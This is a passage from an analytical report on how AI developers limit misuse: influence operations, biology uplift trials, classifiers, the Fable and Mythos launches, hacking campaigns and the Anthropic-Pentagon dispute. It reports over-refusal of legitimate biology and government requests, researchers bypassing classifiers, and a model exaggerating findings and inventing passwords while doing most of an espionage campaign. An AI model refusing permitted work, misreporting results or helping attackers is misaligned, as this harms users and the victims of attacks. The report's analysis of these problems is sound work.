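| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| French agency's news sites | At least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
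| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Over 500 social media channels scraped to profile people | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| Iranian state institutions | Paid campaigns on more than 100 channels | 3 |
| Emirati campaign | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |

The companies don't seem to apply the scale the same way. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI gave "Stop News" a 2 for posting on several platforms without reaching real communities, even though its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views. OpenAI had originally rated that operation 3, partly because British websites seemed to be its partners, but researchers then found that the operators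 had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add material without permission.

A deeper problem is that some operators don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but not for ones like the commercial service of 2025. Another example is the Emirati campaign, whose operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience, but if it swayed a few diplomats, it could matter more than a million views on TikTok.

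### Few readers, but perhaps more persuasion

The argument against alarm is that writing was never the main difficulty for influence operations. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helps operators produce and translate more material, but does not help them put it in front of people in a credible way. Two years later, the evidence mostly supports this. In August 2025, the main X account of "Stop News" had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. A Telegram post that Claude helped write for Sputnik Moldova got about 2,000 views.

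The exceptions reached people in other ways. The operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station, and the Iranian journalists reached the audiences of real publications. Cheap AI-written text is most useful to someone who already has readers or listeners, which suggests that developers should worry more about state broadcasters than about newly created accounts.

The case for concern is that models can also hold conversations, thousands of them at once, and researchers have found in experiments that talking with an AI model can shift people's political opinions. But participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and usually read what the model writes, while a propagandist's targets can scroll past it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but still considers the campaigns'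 effect on public opinion an open question.

One of Anthropic's cases comes close to the experimental setting. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They already trusted the person they thought was writing, so the operators did not have to win an audience first.

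A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. A video that gets 60,000 views and changes the mind of one viewer in 10,000 persuades six people. A model that talks to 1,000 people who trust it and changes the mind of one in 20 persuades 50. The campaign using the model would look much smaller on the Breakout Scale, and the developer may be the only outsider able to notice it, because it can read the conversations.

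## Models that could help with biological weapons or hacking

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly let customers ask for political posts and then ban the propagandists they catch. But they try to stop their models from answering questions about dangerous biology and hacking, even though this turns away many scientists and security engineers with honest questions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic went further and kept its strongest model off general sale for two months.

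Developers seem at first to have little commercial reason to prevent such misuse, because nearly everyone a biological weapon could kill is an outsider, and so are the patients of a hospital whose computers a hacker has locked.

The benefit of the restrictions depends on *uplift*, which is how much more harm a person could cause with a model than without it. If a model tells a would-be attacker only what he could find in a library, blocking those answers inconveniences students without protecting anyone.

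### Trials with volunteers

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some volunteers a model and others only the internet. OpenAI did this in 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students, who answered written questions about making a biological threat. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people from outside science and 47 with a scientific background, none of them biologists, worked through biology problems on a computer.

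None of this shows whether the volunteers could have carried out a plan. Laboratory work takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, therefore put novices in a real laboratory, in a study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

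| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Scores out of 10 rose by 0.88 for biologists and 0.25 for students, which could be chance |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plan | 63% of the marks with Claude Opus 4, 25% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | About four times as accurate with a model |
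| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished the central tasks with a model, 6.6% without |

Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured their abilities rather than their safeguards. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory with no teacher. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

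Only four people with models and five without finished the three central tasks. The models seemed to help a little along the way. People who had them were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

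So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

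Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, but he could take much longer than eight weeks. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models. The forum advised on the study's design but had no authority over it.

### What the trials show about current models

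The gap between the computer trial and the laboratory trial suggests that models could already give novices good answers in 2025, but novices struggled to use them in the laboratory. Part of the problem was that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices could not spot the errors.

Both causes may have weakened since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a gene therapy task on which the company's newest models beat specialised protein software without any training for the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions a new standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly, which could eventually reduce the need for people with laboratory skills.

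Anthropic used to focus on novices, but it now also worries that well-funded teams with some expertise could use a model to speed up risky research. In June 2026, it judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help such teams. It concluded that the version released that September could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about how much a model would help expert teams or whether it could replace rare experts.

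These judgements rest on tests by specialists, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger. No randomised laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published, so the best-designed studies cover models that are now more than a year old.

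The evidence on hacking is more direct because hackers work on computers. If a model finds a flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it, a tester can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Criminals and spies have also used earlier models in real attacks.

### The first strict safeguards

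Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them unless it could show that the model was comfortably below a danger threshold, which became harder as test scores rose. The safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they also included better protection against theft of the model's parameters, since a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards.

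OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the product as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies rely heavily on classifiers. An input classifier checks the customer's request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic writes rules for what is and isn't allowed, generates many example conversations of each kind, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. It can change the rules and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model.

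These safeguards need extra computing and wrongly refuse some harmless requests, but both problems have shrunk quickly. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) needed 23.7% more computing and increased refusals of ordinary customers' requests by 0.38 percentage points. A successor published in January 2026 needed only about 1% more computing and wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests. It checks every conversation with a method that needs very little computing, and runs a more thorough check only when something looks suspicious. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, false refusals would fall from 380,000 to about 50,000.

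Averages like these understate how often scientists' questions are wrongly flagged, because most customers never ask about chemistry. The early classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of fairly easy chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set written for people with advanced training. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to evade, so a developer can partly solve the problem by using more computing power.

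Outside researchers have found large differences between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences for danger, tested three of Anthropic's models on toxins and harmless sequences:

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

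Opus 4.8 refused to assess far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet 5, while the difference for toxins was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers caution that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model identified the sequence as dangerous. But the comparison suggests that much of Sonnet 5's caution hindered honest users without making anyone safer.

### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. CyberScoop reports that executives called it too dangerous for public release. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

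On 9 June, Anthropic began selling a successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to approved partners. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The company calls this a *fallback* and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

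A fallback loses the developer less than a refusal does, because the customer still gets an answer and pays for it. This made it practical to block requests very broadly. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would reach only more harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin" and says that Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch, covering almost everything in biology.

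Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same problem to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. All eight could produce the same demonstration.

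Customers got access back on 1 July, after almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The classifier helped get the product back on sale, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it did almost nothing to stop hackers, who could have used any of the other models.

Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in stages:

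| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on sale | Opus 4.8 answers most biology and chemistry questions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | More false refusals in programming |
| 7 August | New biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may find software flaws but not write attacks | About 60% fewer hacking-related interruptions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool |
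| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Wider vetting programmes and a price cut of 20% |

The 85% and 60% figures reflect more than changes in accuracy. Part of September's improvement came from Anthropic allowing customers to search for software flaws, which it had deliberately blocked before. Allowing more requests reduces mistaken blocks even if the safeguards get no better at recognizing misuse. The August change mainly let Fable answer everyday health questions and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

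### Who gets the less restricted model

Professionals can apply for *vetted access*, in which a developer gives a less restricted model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Under the November arrangement, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos costs the same as Fable, at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that security teams can also apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of some of Anthropic's cheaper models.

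OpenAI has similar programmes. It announced special access for vetted life scientists in 2025 and began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work, in February 2026.

Vetted access screens out risky customers much better than X's paywall for Grok or Meta's penalty bids, because a criminal who would pay almost any amount for a model may still be unwilling to prove their identity. The developer also earns nothing extra from the risky customers it accepts.

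The main drawback of vetting is that it favours established organisations. A hospital or a large bank can easily document its purpose, but an independent researcher who finds security flaws in his spare time may have no employer to vouch for him. In September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so most of the world's biologists and security staff had no access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that approval requirements and high costs have widened the gap between rich and poor security teams. Attackers may then concentrate on organisations without access.

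Anthropic has tried to narrow that gap indirectly. It announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and put Mythos into Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Through that product, a small company can benefit from the stronger model without being able to use it on somebody else's computers.

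### Complaints and lost business

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would pass some questions to an older model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable was the best model available. Anthropic itself acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

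Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days so that it could study attacks spread over many requests. This created a separate privacy problem for those customers. Banks and law firms, for example, often have strict rules about where their data may go. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement "carries real costs for us with customers".

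By September, Anthropic had changed its data retention requirement. It worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer's own staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without any data retention. Less than three months after calling retention an important part of its defences, Anthropic had waived the requirement for some of its most valuable customers. The waiver is probably a small risk if these are well-known companies. But self-review is a weak protection if the person misusing the model is also the reviewer.

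Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the September release may be the start of a new pattern, in which a developer must address customers' concerns about price, privacy and false refusals as well as offer a more intelligent model.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much business the restrictions cost. The company sold its strongest model only to selected partners for two months, then lost all sales of Fable for almost three weeks because of the government's order. Drug companies could not fully use Fable for several months. The under-5% figure for fallbacks is a poor guide to this loss because it counts sessions, not what customers would have spent. A drug company that tries Fable twice and gives up adds only two sessions to the count, even if it might have become a very large customer.

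The broad blocks also let Anthropic start selling Fable earlier. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. It chose to inconvenience biologists so that it could reach programmers sooner, who were probably a much larger market.

### Two hacking campaigns in 2025

Hackers had already used Claude by then. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, choose which data to steal and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. If the criminal had the most expensive personal subscription, at $200 a month, Anthropic would take more than 200 years to collect $500,000 in fees.

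The second campaign was an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords.

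Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm its account. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If it counts individual steps, a person who made a few crucial choices may have contributed more than the remaining 10–20% suggests.

Anthropic describes the strict safeguards of May 2025 as narrowly focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not meant to stop hacking, so they did not fail in these campaigns. For hacking, the company relied mostly on Claude's training to refuse and on investigators who looked for abuse, who found these operations only after victims had lost data. Fable launched the next June with hacking classifiers that covered much more than writing attacks, including searching for targets and moving through a network.

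Anthropic investigated the attacks and warned the victims, which gave possible plaintiffs information that a more secretive developer would have kept to itself. A rule that punished developers for every reported case would therefore discourage them from looking for misuse, unless it also punished them for failing to look.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies are voluntary, and several allow a developer to do less if its competitors do less. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to adjust only if it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

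A footnote in Anthropic's policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, the company would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning is partly sound. Suppose two models would serve an attacker equally well. If both developers block him, he loses the help. If only one does, he uses the other model, and the developer that blocked him has lost some honest customers without preventing any harm. A safeguard is therefore worth much more to outsiders when every developer has it, which is a good argument for regulation over relying on each company's promise.

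But the clauses also weaken each company's reason to keep its safeguards. A developer that wants to relax them needs to find only one careless rival, and it decides for itself whether the rival's protection is comparable. The best model may also be months ahead of the others, and its developer can deny attackers that advantage whatever its competitors do. The clauses are most reasonable for abilities that many models share, such as those in the Amazon report, and least reasonable for abilities that only one company's model has.

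Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have invoked its clause publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic instead rewrote its policy, dropping its central promise not to go ahead with a more capable model unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations of Mythos Preview, says the revision also puts less weight on fixed capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, which the company explains in regular reports.

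An overall judgement can be wiser than a threshold, since a model can pass or fail a particular test for reasons that have little to do with danger. But an overall judgement also makes it much harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its word. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, had already accused the company of dropping an earlier promise to define its next level of safeguards before it needed the current one. The post notes that the US then had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

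Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public weeks after weakening its written promise, so it evidently had reasons to restrict the model that did not depend on the old policy. Those reasons may not last if a competitor starts taking its customers.

### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers protect only a model that runs on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, and can remove much of its tendency to refuse with some further training.

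Before publishing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a determined attacker could do. Its researchers concluded that this version still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open-weight models could already do. The test is sensible, but its result can go out of date as people find better ways to train and use the same model, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if that happens.

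The value of restricting a closed model depends on its lead over open-weight models. If they catch up after nine months, a classifier delays attackers by up to nine months and then mostly inconveniences honest customers. That delay can still be very useful in cybersecurity, because companies with vetted access can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Biological defenses can't be improved as quickly, since developing a new vaccine or better disease surveillance takes years.

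Kimi K2.7's success with the Amazon example shows only that it could perform one fairly easy task, not that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos. Anthropic ran the test and wanted to show that the disputed behaviour was ordinary.

Anthropic also blocks *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. The company says this is a safety measure, because a competitor could release the copied abilities without safeguards. It is one of the few safeguards that mostly benefit the developer. Anthropic would have good reason to stop rivals from copying its product even if models could not help anyone build a weapon.

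### Why developers are strictest here

A developer loses very little business from a narrow block on weapons questions compared with a block on fraud, because few honest customers need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. Even a small fear of scandal could justify a block that affects one request in several thousand. This probably explains much of developers' readiness to act in 2025, when there was hardly any proof of uplift.

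It explains Fable's safeguards less well, because almost every biology student and drug company ran into them. To get an idea of what a purely commercial developer would have to believe, suppose it is worth $500 billion and would lose everything if its model contributed to a catastrophe, and that no insurer would fully cover the loss.

| Safeguard | Profit given up each year | Yearly chance of ruin at which it breaks even |
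|---|---|---|
| Narrow block on weapons questions | $5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Broad block on biology | $500 million | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures assume that the safeguard removes all the risk. If it removes only half, the developer must believe the danger is twice as high to justify it. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is not absurd for a company that thinks its model could significantly help a well-funded team, but it is a high probability to act on without any commercial evidence.

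Developers also have non-commercial reasons to fear a catastrophe. A pandemic could kill their own staff and their families, who can't protect themselves from it as easily as they can from a romance scam. Many people at these companies have also worried about catastrophic risks for years, and some joined for that reason. This explanation fits well with Anthropic's decision to keep blocking professional biology after it unblocked health questions, even though drug companies are wealthy customers and Anthropic calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

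Expected regulation explains the restrictions of 2026 better than those of 2025. American developers faced no binding federal rules on these abilities when Opus 4 came out. By June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, and ten days later the government showed that it could take a model away from every customer overnight, without evidence that anyone had been harmed. A jailbreak that embarrassed Anthropic in Washington would now hurt the company far more than most actual misuse, which gave it a reason to block even tasks that older models could do.

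Reputation's role is harder to judge. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals benefits from looking careful. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is, and some of the publicity around Mythos surely helped Anthropic's sales. But a company can get that publicity without keeping the safeguards strict after launch, when they mostly irritate customers.

The order in which Anthropic loosened its safeguards suggests that lost customers mattered as well. It loosened them first for health questions, schoolwork and searching for software flaws, where complaints were common and the danger was low. It kept them strict longest in areas such as virology, where there were fewer customers and the possible harm was greatest. A developer trying to do the most good would probably have chosen nearly the same order as one trying to make the most money, so Anthropic's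 motive can't be inferred from these decisions. Professional drug research is the best test because the potential harm to outsiders and the potential lost sales are both large. Anthropic kept that work off Fable and directed the customers to a vetting process, which limits the danger and lets it eventually earn money from them.

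## Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon and on Chinese-owned companies

A scammer or propagandist who loses an account can do little to hurt the developer. Anthropic has also turned away large customers that use their own names, including companies with Chinese owners and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department responded by labelling Anthropic a national security risk, and the two were still in court in November 2026.

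People disagree about whether the uses Anthropic refused are misuse. A fraudster knows he is hurting his victim, but a Chinese-owned company in Singapore may only want help with its accounts, and a general who lets software choose targets may be obeying the law and expect to save lives. If misuse includes harmful uses that break the developer's rules, a developer can turn a lawful use into misuse by banning it.

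### Companies with Chinese owners

Anthropic did not sell its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but companies based there could still get them through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* announced a rule against this. The rule bars any organisation controlled through its owners from a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a country. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others.

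Anthropic gave two main reasons for its limits on Chinese-owned companies. The first was that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its staff object, so work done with Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. The second was to stop Chinese competitors from catching up through distillation, an aim that also protects Anthropic's own business.

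A rule based on ownership is easy to apply because Anthropic doesn't have to read anyone's conversations or guess at motives, but it ignores how customers use Claude. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that uses Claude to write furniture descriptions, the firm loses access even though its descriptions harm nobody. Another firm that hides its Chinese owner may keep access and use Claude for something harmful.

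The announcement gives no figure for the lost sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion when it introduced the rule, RTÉ reported, and at $965 billion in a later funding round. Customers elsewhere may have driven all of that growth, so it is little evidence of what the rule cost.

There is also little evidence on what the excluded companies did next. Some may have switched to Chinese models. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China too, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of American chatbots has encouraged Chinese companies to build their own. If customers did switch, the rule gave Anthropic's Chinese competitors more revenue, which works against the rule's second aim. Others may have used middlemen. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were getting round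 controls on American technology.

The outsiders whom the rule might protect, such as people spied on by a Chinese agency, were unlikely to sue Anthropic. But the rule carried little political risk, because officials in Washington were unlikely to punish an American company for refusing Chinese customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

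### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military work were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement.

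These two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The limits might still have protected people, because officials often try to follow contracts and a whistleblower could point to a breach.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*,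 points out that the label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

Amodei refused publicly two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) stressed that Anthropic did not oppose military work. The company had been the first developer of the most advanced models to put them on the government's classified networks.

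### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case is partly about democratic control. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can replace the politicians in charge of it, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. If a company can forbid the use of its models in autonomous weapons, it could later forbid their use in a particular war.

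The practical argument against the limits is at least as good. "Mass surveillance" is a vague term, and an officer has no time to debate what it covers during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The government also pointed to a 2025 incident in which an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, but a false refusal in combat could get soldiers killed. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would also have to know which company's model he was using to know what he could do with it.

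Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

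Anthropic replied that it understood its own product's weaknesses. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address things that AI makes possible. For example, it may be legal for an agency to collect scattered facts about one person's movements, purchases and friends. A model could assemble such facts into profiles of millions of people, which no agency had the staff to do when Congress wrote the rules. A requirement that uses be lawful would then do little to limit such surveillance.

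The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have had little effect on its plans in the short run. But it may have worried that other suppliers would then ask for their own limits.

Both positions are reasonable in a negotiation. A buyer can reject a seller's terms, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It is harder to say what a government may do to a company that refuses its terms, beyond rejecting the deal and changing suppliers.

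### The supply-chain label

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement barred a company selling boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

The formal designation in early March was much narrower than Hegseth's ban. The day after the designation arrived, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. The government later conceded that no law allowed the wider ban, but never withdrew it.

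Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify the label. He argued that an AI model is a "black box" and that a hostile supplier could hide biases in it or change its behaviour during a war. As evidence of hostility, he cited Anthropic's contract demands, its statements to the press, and an occasion when someone at the company had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

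The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system | A broader set of risks, with no bad motive needed |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the label |
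| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

### Two courts, two answers

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law she applied is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a copy of Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

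Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage because of how the government had acted. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying its product only days before he called that product a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model capable of hacking that the company was then giving only to selected partners.

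Signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed a developer's ability to sabotage its model through an update, and a developer planning to do so would probably sign and say nothing. The fear of sabotage still has some basis, because no test can rule out every hidden behaviour and a developer with strong views about war might be tempted.

The Washington court answered a different legal question. Its majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, says the court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that this law did not require one. The majority considered it part of Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil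 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judges have good reason to be cautious. They can't easily tell how much a commander should trust a supplier, and people may die if a court wrongly keeps an unreliable model in a weapons system. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the label because the country was at war, while the company faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported.

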